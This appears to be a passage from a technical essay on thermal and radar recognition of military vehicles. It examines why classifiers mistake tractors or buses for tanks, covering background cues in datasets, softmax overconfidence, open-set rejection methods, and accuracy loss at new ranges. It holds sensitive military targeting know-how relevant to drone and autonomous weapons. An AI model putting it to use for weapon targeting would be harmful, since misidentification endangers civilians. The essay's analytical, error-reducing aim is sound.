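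In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) repeated the test with a modern network. He took image chips 128 pixels square and blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the missing vehicle. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing and 99.1% with whole chips. The network had first been trained on ordinary photographs, one of the precautions that the essay on the tank story recommends.

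A high score on bare ground proves that the ground can be used to identify the vehicle, but not that a network uses it when the vehicle is visible. Shaya's network did nearly as well (98.5%) on the vehicle alone. But when Belloni and colleagues, whose work Shaya reviews, removed the ground from test images, their classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle (27%). The edited images were unlike anything in training, which may account for some of the drop.

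Nobody has fully explained why the ground is so informative. According to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), the BMP-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 images come from one recording campaign and the images of the other vehicles come from another. A network could use differences between the campaigns to divide the vehicles into two groups, but other differences must help it distinguish the vehicles within each group. Shaya notes that the collection details that might explain the rest aren't public.

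ATRNet-STAR, a newer radar set, has 40 civilian vehicle models in five scenes, and eight of the models are buses or vans. A network shown only the ground identified the model with 63.3% accuracy, against 2.5% by chance. When Shaya trained on simple scenes and tested on new, cluttered ones, accuracy was only 22.8% on whole chips and 30.8% when he showed the network only the vehicle, because the background no longer matched what it had learned and misled it. But removing the background recovered only eight points, so most of the loss in a new scene must have other causes, and developers can't solve the problem just by cropping tightly.

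### Simulated and generated images

When real images are scarce, developers can make artificial ones. D'Acremont and colleagues tried this in 2019 with OKTAL-SE, a program that can simulate new thermal scenes from real signatures and records of the atmosphere. They trained a small network of seven convolutional layers for use on real DSIAC images. Poster and colleagues point out that d'Acremont's team didn't specify the distances they used, which makes their results hard to compare with later ones.

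Mital and colleagues used the Unity game engine to render eight of the DSIAC vehicles in mid-wave infrared. Their 9,000 real training images showed the vehicles from two opposite directions, and the test images showed them turned by about 90 degrees. A small YOLO detector trained on only the real images scored 90.0% in mean average precision on the test images. Adding 9,000 simulated images that covered the missing angles raised the score to 94.6%.

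The simulated images also made the detector slightly more likely to confuse certain vehicles, which the average does not show. It labelled the SUV a BTR-70 armoured carrier 57 times. Mital and colleagues traced these errors to the SUV's hot bonnet, which appeared in much the same position as the BTR-70's hot exhaust when the two vehicles faced opposite ways. They made the simulated SUV's bodywork look more like the real vehicle's, so that the network would learn to use the side and rear, and the errors fell to 24. To stop the detector confusing the ZSU-23-4 with the BTR-70, they made the simulation less realistic by darkening the ZSU's engine. Together, the two changes brought the score to 96.1%.

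This result is direct thermal evidence that a network can mistake a civilian vehicle for an armoured one because of where its engine is, and that better training images can reduce the error. But the simulation filled in only the missing angles of known vehicles. The study used only night images, to avoid modelling sunlight, and the researchers set the surface properties by hand until the rendered vehicles roughly matched real ones. Nobody could do the same for a tractor with this dataset, because the dataset has no thermal image of a tractor to match. Someone would first have to measure a tractor's temperatures or calculate them from a physical model.

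Images generated from existing pictures also add no new vehicles to the training set. *Multiple View Generation* describes a network that predicts how a vehicle in one infrared image would look from other angles. Its average error was 0.0009, compared with 0.0056 for an earlier method, though the earlier method worked on larger images. Kwan and colleagues made 64 extra images from every picture of a vehicle by mirroring, rescaling and rotating it and changing its brightness. Such copies can make a network less sensitive to size and brightness.

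Semi-supervised learning could let developers add new vehicles to the training set without labelling every frame. A model trained on labelled images assigns labels to a large body of unlabelled footage, and developers add the frames it labels with the highest confidence to the training set. A related method transfers what a network has learned from labelled visible-light images to unlabelled thermal ones. Poster and colleagues mention work of this kind by VS and colleagues on the DSIAC dataset.

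Unlabelled footage from farms and roads would contain plenty of tractors and buses, but training a model on its own labels for that footage can make the confusion worse. If a model with no label for tractors is run on images of 1,000 tractors and labels 200 of them as tanks with high confidence, the next round of training will include those 200 tractors as examples of tanks. A person has to check at least the images that the model labels as targets.

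### Wartime footage

Wartime footage is more varied than test-range footage, with vehicles that are muddy, damaged or fitted with improvised armour, in every season and among ordinary traffic. It also shows vehicles from above, whereas the DSIAC cameras stood on the ground. DSIAC has appealed for air-to-ground images for military research. Ukraine has the best-known collection of wartime footage. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had stored about two million hours of it since 2022.

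That is hundreds of thousands of times as much footage as the DSIAC infrared clips, but the number of hours doesn't show how much is thermal or reliably labelled. In its appeal, DSIAC ranked nine desirable features of a dataset by importance, placing labels seventh and location and weather eighth. A network needs labels to learn to tell a tank from a tractor. Labels based on the crew's judgement at the time repeat any mistakes the crew made. If an operator mistook a tractor for a tank, struck it and logged it as a tank, the training data would contain a tractor labelled as a tank.

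Drone crews also film mostly what they are looking for. Tanks will tend to appear in cratered fields near the front and buses in towns, so a model can again tell them apart by the background, as with scrub and asphalt. It could also learn to rely on the markings that a drone's software draws on the picture, such as a crosshair over every target. The essay on the tank story mentions an older kind of image classifier that recognised horses by the copyright marks on the photographs.

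Armies also use civilian vehicles. If a drone crew attacks a bus carrying soldiers, "target" may be a correct label for that bus at that time. A network trained on footage of the attack will apply the label to other buses, whoever is inside.

### Filming the look-alikes

The most direct remedy is to film tractors and buses. Under the DSIAC scheme, one vehicle needs 18 infrared clips, two at each of nine distances. Adding a tractor and a bus would take 36 minutes of footage, plus the cost of the site and crew. Mital and colleagues could find and reduce the confusion between the SUV and the BTR-70 only because the Army had filmed an SUV.

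A training set needs more than one tractor. MSTAR includes a tank look-alike, a Caterpillar D7 bulldozer, with 299 radar images for training and 274 for testing, but all of them show the same machine, serial number 92V13015. A network that labels it correctly has learned to recognise one bulldozer, perhaps with help from the ground it stood on. A useful thermal set would need several makes of tractor, with and without a plough or trailer, imaged both when cold and after working.

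The look-alikes also have to appear under the same conditions as the targets. Shaya used the 40 civilian vehicles in ATRNet-STAR to test what happens when they don't. In one experiment, the radar pointed down at 15 degrees in some images and at 60 degrees in others. A network trained on 15-degree images of all the vehicles identified 22.4% of the 60-degree test images correctly. Shaya then added 60-degree training images for 30 of the vehicles, keeping the total number of images per vehicle the same. Accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%, and the network misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. It seemed to have learned to associate the 60-degree view with the vehicles it had seen from that angle.

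If the same is true of thermal images, filming tanks by day and night but tractors only by day would teach a network that a warm vehicle at night is probably a tank. Daytime tests would not reveal this problem, because the network would do well on tractors in them. Even if every look-alike in the training set were filmed by day and night, the set would include only those someone thought to film, and could omit other heavy vehicles such as combine harvesters, excavators and fuel tankers.

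### What a dataset should record

Users can find such gaps only if the dataset comes with good records. *Infrared Imagery Datasets* (Knight, 2020), written for DSIAC, describes a good example, the archive at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. It holds infrared and radar measurements of vehicles that were cold, running while parked, or warm from driving, at different hours and against different backgrounds, usually with weather data and verified details of what the images show. Much of the archive is classified, so outsiders can't easily learn from it. The US Army also has a standard procedure, *TOP 02-2-812A* (2011), with data sheets for measuring the infrared radiation of ground vehicles from less than 100 metres away, but it covers military vehicles.

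The DSIAC dataset is better documented than many, with a user's guide, weather data, photographs of the targets and calculated temperature differences between each target and its background. Records should also include how the labels were made, because the method can introduce errors. In DSIAC, a tracking program drew most of the boxes around the vehicles, and people corrected it at intervals. At long range, it sometimes drifted off the target until the next correction. Poster and colleagues had to recalculate the boxes from position data.

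The table sets out what a thermal dataset should record and how the DSIAC infrared images would fill it in.

| Record | What to write down | DSIAC infrared images |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle identity | Make, model, serial number, load and attachments | Ten types, apparently one vehicle of each |
| Engine state | Cold, idling or driven, and for how long | Driven in a circle |
| Weather and time | Temperature, sun, rain, wind, date and hour | Day and night, with weather data |
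| Camera | Waveband, resolution and image processing | Cooled mid-wave camera, 640 × 480 pixels |
| Place | Site, background, distance and viewing angle | One dry valley, 1 to 5 km, from slightly above |
| Label source | Who or what made each label, and who checked it | Tracking program with manual corrections |
| What is absent | Vehicles, conditions and views that the set lacks | Buses, farm tractors, bulldozers, parked cold vehicles, long-wave images, views from a drone |

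Dataset makers are more likely to leave out the last row than any other, because nothing in the images prompts them to write it. DSIAC's description correctly says that the targets include civilian vehicles, but the dataset contains only one pickup and one SUV. A developer could easily take the description to mean that the dataset can teach a network what civilian traffic looks like.

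## Why a classifier with a fixed list of classes calls a tractor a tank

A fixed-list (closed-set) classifier can assign only the classes it learned in training. The list is often short. *YOLOatr* used 3,600 images each of a T-72, a BRDM-2 armoured car, a pickup and an SUV to develop its thermal detector. That detector can only mislabel a tractor as one of those four or miss it. The missing class explains why any label will be wrong, but not why the label should be "tank" or why the classifier should give it a high probability.

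### How training divides up the images

A neural network first reduces an image to a set of numbers called features, which might respond to a hot patch at one end of a vehicle or a row of warm wheels. It then computes a score for each class. In the usual design, the score for class k is a weighted sum of the features:

sₖ = wₖ · f(x) + bₖ

Here f(x) stands for the features of image x, wₖ for the weights and bₖ for a constant. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights and the features until most labelled tanks score highest as tanks and most labelled pickups as pickups.

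The boundary between "tank" and "pickup" consists of the points where the classifier scores both classes equally. The training images determine where it runs between the tanks and the pickups, but the tank region extends indefinitely on the side away from the boundary. Together, the regions of the listed classes cover every possible image, so an image of a tractor or a cow has to fall into one of them.

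How the network labels a tractor depends on what it had to learn to separate the classes it was given. Measuring the hot engine and checking for warm tracks may be enough to tell tanks from pickups in heat images. A crawler tractor has both, so a network that relies on these features would label it a tank. A turret would distinguish the tank from the tractor, but training does little to make the network rely on turrets if it can already separate tanks from pickups without them. A network trained with a different list of classes might label the same tractor differently.

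The classifier's confidence usually grows with an object's distance from the boundary between classes, even if the object is also farther from all the training images. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, point out that a fixed-list classifier assigns unknown objects to known classes with high confidence because its training included no unknown objects.

### The softmax formula

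Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

Pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / [e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_K)]

Pᵢ is the probability of class i on a list of K classes. The exponentials in softmax make every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Classifying Objects in LWIR Imagery via CNNs* (Rodger, Connor and Robertson, 2016) used softmax in a classifier for long-wave thermal images. In one demonstration, the classifier assigned probabilities of 0.7769 to aeroplane, 0.2202 to false alarm and 0.0028 to land vehicle.

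Suppose a classifier has three classes (tank, armoured carrier and pickup) and gives a tractor scores of 4.0, 1.5 and 1.0 for them. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 4.5 and 2.7, which add up to 61.8. The classifier therefore gives the tractor a probability of 54.6 / 61.8, or 0.88, of being a tank.

Suppose that another tractor scores −4.0, −6.5 and −7.0. Every score is eight lower than before, so the evidence for every class is weak. But this only divides every exponential by the same number, about 2,981, which cancels out of the formula and leaves the probability of a tank at 0.88.

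The 0.88 is the probability that the object is a tank, assuming it is a tank, a carrier or a pickup. A tractor is none of these, so for a tractor the number doesn't indicate how likely the object is to be a tank. The probability can also rise even when the mix of features hasn't changed. If the network finds the same features twice as strongly and the constants are zero, the scores double from 4.0, 1.5 and 1.0 to 8, 3 and 2, and the probability of a tank rises to 0.99.

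### Detectors that can answer "nothing here"

Many detectors, including YOLOv5, on which *YOLOatr* is based, avoid the shared total by scoring each class separately. YOLOv5 puts each class score s through the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so the results needn't add up to 1 and can all be close to zero. It also multiplies each result by a score for whether any object is at that spot. The table compares the two formulas for the two tractors, leaving out the object score.

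| | Tank | Armoured carrier | Pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tractor: score | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Softmax | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Separate scoring | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Second tractor: score | −4.0 | −6.5 | −7.0 |
| Softmax | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Separate scoring | 0.018 | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |

Scoring each class separately solves the problem with the second tractor, whose scores all fall below any sensible threshold, so the detector reports nothing. But the detector still labels the first tractor a tank, with even more confidence than before.

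The background in the training images determines which of the two cases a real tractor resembles. A detector learns from whole frames, and training lowers its scores everywhere outside the labelled boxes. If unlabelled tractors appear in those frames, the detector learns to ignore them along with bushes and rocks. In the DSIAC footage, the background is a dry valley without farm machinery. A detector trained on it learns that scrub is not a tank, but it sees no example showing that an object with a hot engine and warm tracks may not be a tank.

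Tests on visible-light images confirm that letting a detector report nothing gives little protection against mislabeling unknown objects. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on finding aircraft in radar images, reports that Dhamija was the first to study how standard detectors respond to objects outside their class lists. Dhamija found that most of the detectors were overconfident when they mistook an unknown object for a known one.

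### Letting the system reject what it does not know

An obvious remedy is to let the system label an object "unknown". Researchers call this open-set recognition. The classifier has to sort objects into the known classes and reject those that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection is a broader term for methods that flag any input unlike the training data. Such inputs may include a known tank in unfamiliar weather. Most methods score how familiar an input looks and reject it if the score is below a threshold.

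The simplest score is the highest softmax probability. At a threshold of 0.9, the system would reject both tractors in the example, and at 0.85 it would accept both. A short class list can make the threshold hard to set. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) tested networks on visible-light street scenes with obstacles missing from the training data. With only three classes, two standard networks reached a 95% true-positive rate only at a threshold of 1.0, the top of the scale, which left no room to adjust it.

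An energy score restores the information that softmax discards. It is the negative logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula:

E = −ln [e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_K)]

The first tractor has an energy of −4.12 and the second 3.88, so a rule that rejects high energies would reject the second. It would accept the first, because its strong scores give it an energy as low as a real tank's. *OSAD* reports that Joseph and colleagues found higher energies for unknown classes in visible-light images, but criticises their method for needing labelled examples of unknown objects. A developer who has labelled images of tractors could add a tractor class instead.

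Other methods measure the distance between the features of a new image and those of the training images. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) ran a set of reference images through the network, scaled each image's features to the same overall length, and measured the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the set. They treated a new image as an outlier if it was farther from its nearest neighbour than 99% of the reference images were from theirs. In the bicycle study, a similar measure reached the 95% rate at a threshold of 0.72, well short of the top of the scale. But a tractor whose features closely match a tank's will also be close to the tanks by this measure.

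Developers can also train the network to give uncertain answers for things that are not on the list. In outlier training, they add images of such things and penalise any answer except an equal probability for every class, which is 0.33 each on a list of three. The added images need no labels beyond the fact that they show something not on the list. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average false-positive rate of 2.5% on visible-light road scenes for a method that builds on outlier training. That figure counts pixels, and the unusual objects in a road scene may resemble the listed classes much less than a tractor resembles a tank.

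### A class for everything else

The most direct method is to give the classifier a class for non-targets. Rodger and colleagues did this in their long-wave thermal study. They had about 11,000 images of people, land vehicles, helicopters, aeroplanes and drones, plus a "false alarm" class of things that often trigger detectors, such as the edges of moving clouds, bushes, branches and the corners of buildings. In the test, the network labelled eight of the 246 false-alarm images (3%) as targets. When the researchers added a class for long-range targets, it labelled 16 of 201 (8%) as targets.

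The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so a new landscape might produce more errors. The class also contained no vehicles that looked like targets, because every land vehicle counted as a target. A classifier that has to separate tanks from tractors would learn nothing useful from images of clouds and branches. Similarly, *FDCT* uses a small thermal set with a class called "unknown", but a network can learn only from the objects in such a class.

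Pulella, Sica and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery*, chose harder examples for a radar classifier. They marked 2,334 aircraft in 60 satellite images, used the four most common types (1,614 examples) as targets, and put the other eight types in the non-target class. They also took 150 background patches from each image, 60% of which had strong radar reflections like those from man-made objects. These patches are the most useful for training because they are the easiest to mistake for aircraft. For a thermal classifier, the equivalent would be a non-target class made up mostly of tractors, buses and trucks rather than empty ground.

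### How to measure rejection

Researchers usually measure a rejection method by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of known objects the system accepts against the share of unknown objects it accepts, at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a known object gets a higher familiarity score than an unknown one (Inkawhich 2023, *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*). An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

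Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it doesn't show how many tractors the system would accept at the threshold in use. A more practical measure is the share of unknowns the system accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of known targets. If it accepts 950 of 1,000 tanks and 300 of 1,000 tractors, that share is 30%.

A classifier can have a high AUROC and still accept many unknown objects. If the scores of known and unknown objects follow two bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.99 means 5% of unknown objects pass at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. The share rises to 25% at an AUROC of 0.95, 37% at 0.92 and 55% at 0.86. Real scores don't follow exact bell curves, so these conversions are only a rough guide when researchers publish only the AUROC.

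### A thermal test with held-back vehicles

Safaei and colleagues ran the most relevant thermal experiment. They trained a network on five of eight DSIAC vehicles, chosen at random, and used the other three as unknowns. They repeated this with three random splits, running each three times, at 1, 2 and 3 kilometres and with all three distances combined. The software cropped each vehicle from the frame and enlarged it to a standard size.

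The researchers compared several rejection scores, including softmax confidence, the highest raw score before softmax, and a method of their own. Their method adds a yes/no classifier for each class. The main classifier picks the most likely class, say "tank", and the yes/no classifier for tanks then accepts or rejects that choice. To train the yes/no classifiers, they used each image as a positive example for its own class and a negative example for the wrong class it most resembled. The table gives the AUROC on thermal images.

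| Rejection score | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | 0.946 | 0.935 | 0.837 | 0.888 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.861 | 0.920 |
| Yes/no classifier | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.875 | 0.929 |

Softmax confidence did better than the highest raw score on the combined images, even though the raw score keeps the difference between strong and weak evidence and softmax loses it. One possible reason is that a cool or distant tank also gets low raw scores for every class, so a rule that rejects weak evidence also rejects real targets. Energy scores may also do worse than softmax confidence, because with three classes the energy, with its sign reversed, is never more than 1.1 above the highest raw score.

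Even so, by the bell-curve estimate, softmax confidence on the combined thermal images would accept more than a third of the unknown vehicles at the 95% setting, and the yes/no classifiers would accept about a third. The yes/no classifiers helped more when the network had to name the five known vehicles and reject the rest, raising accuracy from 78.1% to 86.4%. That accuracy figure counts both missed targets and accepted unknowns as errors, so readers can't calculate a false-call rate from it.

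All the methods did worse at 3 kilometres, where the vehicles cover fewer pixels. At some distance, a tank and a tractor can produce the same image, and enlarging the crop adds no information. Any rejection score will then be the same for both, so the system can't reject the tractor without also rejecting the tank.

Results at 3 kilometres also varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation was 0.071 for softmax confidence and 0.086 for the yes/no classifiers, so the choice of unknown vehicles probably matters a great deal. Telling a held-back pickup from five armoured vehicles should be much easier than telling a held-back BMP-2 from a BTR-70. The random choice of unknown vehicles mixed easy and hard cases, and none of the eight vehicles was a tractor or a bus. The yes/no classifier for tanks also learns to tell tanks only from the other vehicles on the list, so its training doesn't prepare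 it any better than the main classifier to reject a tractor.

Methods that work on visible-light images may be weaker on thermal ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) tested whether a drone detector's uncertainty estimates could be used to identify badly placed boxes. The AUROC was 0.748 for visible-light images and 0.560, close to chance, for infrared. The gap was the same for small and large drones, so target size can't explain it, and the cause is still unknown. The test measured errors in the box's position rather than its class, but developers who take an uncertainty score from visible-light research should test it again on thermal images.

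### Radar tests with look-alikes

Radar researchers had worked on open-set recognition before Safaei and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of it for ATR. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) lists attempts on the MSTAR images, from older statistical classifiers to networks that generate artificial examples. Some radar tests deliberately used look-alikes.

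Wang, Virtue and Yu (2017), in *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*, trained a network on three MSTAR targets (the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72). The test set had 588 images of these targets and 548 of two confusers, vehicles outside the three classes: a 2S1 self-propelled howitzer and a ZIL-131 truck. The system rejected an image if none of the three class probabilities reached a threshold. With the threshold set to keep 90% of the targets, an ordinary softmax network accepted 56.1% of the confuser images as targets.

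Wang and colleagues then changed the training so that it also pulled images of the same class together and pushed images of different classes apart. They wanted to leave more space between the classes, where an unknown vehicle could fall without being close to any of them. The change reduced the share of accepted confusers to 20.5%. With a milder version, which only pulled each class together, the share was 39.9%.

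Inkawhich, at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compared different kinds of unknowns. In each of 250 runs, he trained a classifier on seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicles and held back the other three as unknowns. He also tested it on simulated vehicles against different backgrounds, handwritten digits and random noise. For outlier training, he used about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of which showed ship-like targets. The table gives the AUROC with 25 training images per vehicle.

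| Unknown images | Ordinary training | Outlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back MSTAR vehicles | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.683 | 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |

After ordinary training, the classifier was more confident about random noise than about real targets nearly 80% of the time. Outlier training almost eliminated that error but barely helped with the held-back vehicles. With an AUROC of 0.84, the classifier would accept about 59% of those vehicles at the 95% setting, according to the bell-curve estimate. A developer who tested rejection only on noise or digits would see a near-perfect score and miss the problem with vehicles.

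When the classifier successfully rejected simulated vehicles, it may have been responding to the background as much as to the vehicle. MSTAR's real vehicles stood on grass, and after outlier training the classifier was much better at rejecting simulated vehicles on roads than on grass. If so, a test that compares tanks in scrub with tractors on asphalt would overstate how well a system rejects tractors.

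More training images of the known vehicles made it considerably easier to recognise unfamiliar ones. With outlier training, the AUROC for held-back vehicles rose from 0.560 with one image per vehicle to 0.672 with five and 0.840 with 25. These are averages, so they don't show how the MSTAR bulldozer did when it was among the held-back vehicles.

A classifier that cannot reject an image has to assign unfamiliar vehicles to classes it knows. In Shaya's radar experiment with missing viewing angles, the network assigned more images of the poorly covered vehicles to better-covered classes as the gap in angle grew, from 26.4% at 15 degrees to 68.7% at 30 and 89.5% at 45. Accuracy on the better-covered vehicles was between 69% and 86%, so a user who saw only those results would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Shaya describes the errors as confident, but he counted labels and did not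 publish the confidence scores, so a confidence threshold might have caught some of the errors.

### Adding the look-alike to the list

Wang and colleagues also trained a network on all ten MSTAR vehicles, including the howitzer and the truck that had served as confusers. With the same improved training, this network labelled 3.0% of the howitzer images and none of the truck images as a BMP-2, BTR-70 or T-72. A network trained without the howitzer and truck had accepted 20.5% of their images as one of those three targets, even with a threshold that also rejected a tenth of the real targets. The ten-class network correctly identified at least 97.8% of the images of each of the three targets.

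The comparison isn't exact, because the ten-class network had more training images and a different test set. The same howitzer and the same truck also appeared in both its training and test images, which makes the task easier than recognising new vehicles. But the difference is large, and adding the look-alikes reduced both kinds of error, whereas a stricter threshold can only reduce one kind by increasing the other.

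Giving the bulldozer its own class did not prevent every error. With a less effective version of the training, the network correctly identified 82.4% of the bulldozer images and labelled 12.7% as a ZSU-23-4, a tracked anti-aircraft gun. The better version reduced those errors to 3.7%. Neither version labelled a bulldozer as a T-72 or T-62 tank, the mistake a person might have expected.

The radar result would need to be tested on a thermal classifier, because radar reflections and heat are different kinds of evidence. It still suggests that a developer worried about tractors should add tractor images to the training data before looking for a better rejection score. Rejection would then be needed only for vehicles the developer did not think to include.

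### What rejection costs

Engineers have long known that a system which rejects more objects makes fewer errors but also labels fewer objects. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), a survey, cites C. Chow's 1970 paper on the best balance between errors and rejections. In target recognition, rejecting more objects means that the system leaves some real targets unlabeled.

A familiarity threshold for rejecting unknown vehicles works less well when viewing conditions change. Inkawhich trained his classifier on radar images taken at an elevation angle of 17 degrees. At 15 degrees, known targets mostly had higher familiarity scores than vehicles held back from training, so a threshold could separate the two groups fairly well. At 30 degrees, the known targets' scores dropped to about the level of the held-back vehicles. A threshold strict enough to reject most of the unknown vehicles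 would then also reject most of the known targets, and lowering it to keep those targets would let many of the unknown vehicles through.

Rainey and colleagues found the same drawback in their distance method. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicles with heavy random noise added, and tested them on real images of the same ten. They had set the threshold to flag about 1% of familiar images, but four of their networks flagged 16% to 32% of the real ones. At an elevation of about 30 degrees, the share was 82% to 96%, though that test had only 114 images of two vehicles.

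The networks could classify many of the rejected images. When the researchers removed the added noise from the simulated images, the four networks flagged between 48% and 92% of them as outliers but still classified them accurately. The network that flagged the most images at 30 degrees was also the most accurate on them. Rainey and colleagues concluded that an outlier score can't replace a measure of accuracy. An outlier check may reject an unfamiliar image of a tank that the classifier would have named correctly, and it may accept a tractor that looks familiar enough.

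Abstaining can still be better than guessing. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) used a confidence threshold on visible-light images of civilian traffic. On 311 images from a different recording setup, the system left 25.0% of the minivans unlabeled, up from 2.4%. The threshold worked as intended, because wrong labels increased very little.

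A system can reject some images without a familiarity score. Shaya suggests that a radar system compare the angle of each new image with the nearest angle in the training data for each candidate class, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The system already has the angle. A thermal system could do the same with distance, time of day and weather if its developers had recorded them. This check would warn of unfamiliar conditions but would not catch a tractor in familiar ones.

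In Wang and colleagues' radar test, the best network rejected about 80% of the look-alikes, along with 10% of the real targets. The ordinary network rejected the same share of targets but only 44% of the look-alikes. Whether either result is acceptable depends on what happens to a rejected vehicle. If an operator takes a second look, rejecting a tank causes some delay. If the weapon chooses targets by itself, the tank gets away, which gives the user a reason to lower the threshold and accept more tractors.

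## What happens when range, season, place or camera changes

A classifier's accuracy, like a rejection threshold, is reliable only in conditions close to those of its training images. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the training data and the data a model processes in use. For a vehicle classifier, this shift can take three forms, each needing a different remedy.

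The same vehicle may look different when conditions change. A network trained on images of a warm, moving T-72 at 1 kilometre may be given an image of a cold, parked one at 3 kilometres. The network can still output the label "T-72", but the new image doesn't resemble the T-72 images it was trained on.

The mix of vehicles may change even if each vehicle looks the same as before. A classifier trained on equal numbers of tanks and tractors implicitly treats the two as equally common. If they are not, and its probabilities were accurate in training, a user can correct the probability of each class k for an image x:

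P(k | x) in use ∝ P(k | x) from the classifier × (share of k in use / share of k in training)

Suppose the classifier gives an image a 0.9 probability of showing a tank and 0.1 of showing a tractor. On a road with 49 tractors for every tank, the corrected probability of a tank is about 0.16. The correction requires a good estimate of the local ratio of tractors to tanks, but no new training.

New kinds of vehicle may also appear, such as a bus when the classifier has no bus class. The formula can't correct for this, because the share of buses in training was zero.

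These changes tend to happen together. If a system developed on a desert range were moved to farmland in autumn, the ground would be cooler, there would be far more tractors than tanks, and the harvesters would be missing from its training data. Most thermal experiments test only changes in appearance and keep the vehicle types the same, so a system will probably perform worse in use than it did in those tests.

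### Half a kilometre farther away

The clearest recent example with military vehicles is *YOLOatr*, which describes a detector trained on 8,064 mid-wave thermal images from the DSIAC dataset. The images showed four vehicles by day and night at 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 kilometres. The detector's mean average precision was 0.996 on other images from those distances, but 0.377 on images of the same vehicles at 3.0 kilometres.

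The table shows the results at 3.0 kilometres. Precision is the share of detections with a given label that were correct, and recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector found and labelled correctly. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half the area they covered together.

| Vehicle | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
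|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 0.699 | 0.618 | 0.622 |
| SUV | 0.562 | 0.373 | 0.393 |
| Pickup | 0.278 | 0.435 | 0.163 |
| BTR-70, as printed | – | – | 0.132 |
| BTR-70, implied by the averages | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| All four | 0.512 | 0.44 | 0.377 |

The printed score of 0.132 for the BTR-70 is probably a mistake. The text describes the pickup as the worst case, and the overall average of 0.377 is correct only if the BTR-70 scored about 0.33. The text also lists a BRDM-2 instead of the BTR-70 as one of the four vehicles. The unmodified YOLOv5's score at 3.0 kilometres is 0.263 in the table but 27.1% in the text. The stated gain of 11.4 points over that baseline matches the table.

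About three in ten "tank" detections at 3.0 kilometres were wrong. *YOLOatr* does not report how many of these were civilian vehicles and how many were clutter, and it lists the lack of any false-alarm analysis among its limitations. Some may have been real tanks with a badly placed box, because at this distance a box of the right size fails the overlap test if it sits three pixels too high.

The published figures put an upper limit on the false-call rate. If the 2,880 test images showed each vehicle equally often, the detector made about 190 wrong "tank" detections. The false-call rate for the pickup and the SUV would be about 13% if all of these detections were on those two vehicles, but it could be close to zero.

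The same calculation gives about 810 wrong "pickup" detections, more than four times as many. In this test, the change in distance led the detector to report too many pickups rather than too many tanks. The test included no tractors or buses, so it is hard to say what the detector would have done with them.

The developers suggest that the score fell because the vehicles were smaller and less detailed and the clutter was different. Size is probably a minor cause. Poster and colleagues found that vehicles in this footage averaged 23 pixels wide at 2.5 kilometres and 19 at 3.0. *YOLOatr*'s training randomly rescaled images by up to 30%, which more than covers that difference.

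The DSIAC clips at 3.0 kilometres show a different view of the valley from those at 2.0 and 2.5, so the background changed as well as the distance. By contrast, the score of 0.996, the only one in the paper's abstract, came from images nearly identical to those in training.

### Earlier tests at new distances

Poster and colleagues designed their 2023 experiment to separate these two kinds of score. They trained detectors on eight DSIAC vehicles at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilometres, then tested them at those distances and halfway between them. The table compares YOLOv5s, a small standard detector, with their own network.

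| Distance | In training? | YOLOv5s | Poster and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.5 km | No | 0.966 | 0.995 |
| 2 km | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2.5 km | No | 0.448 | 0.672 |
| 3 km | Yes | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 3.5 km | No | 0.772 | 0.844 |
| 4 km | Yes | 0.933 | 0.952 |
| 4.5 km | No | 0.194 | 0.273 |
| 5 km | Yes | 0.757 | 0.874 |

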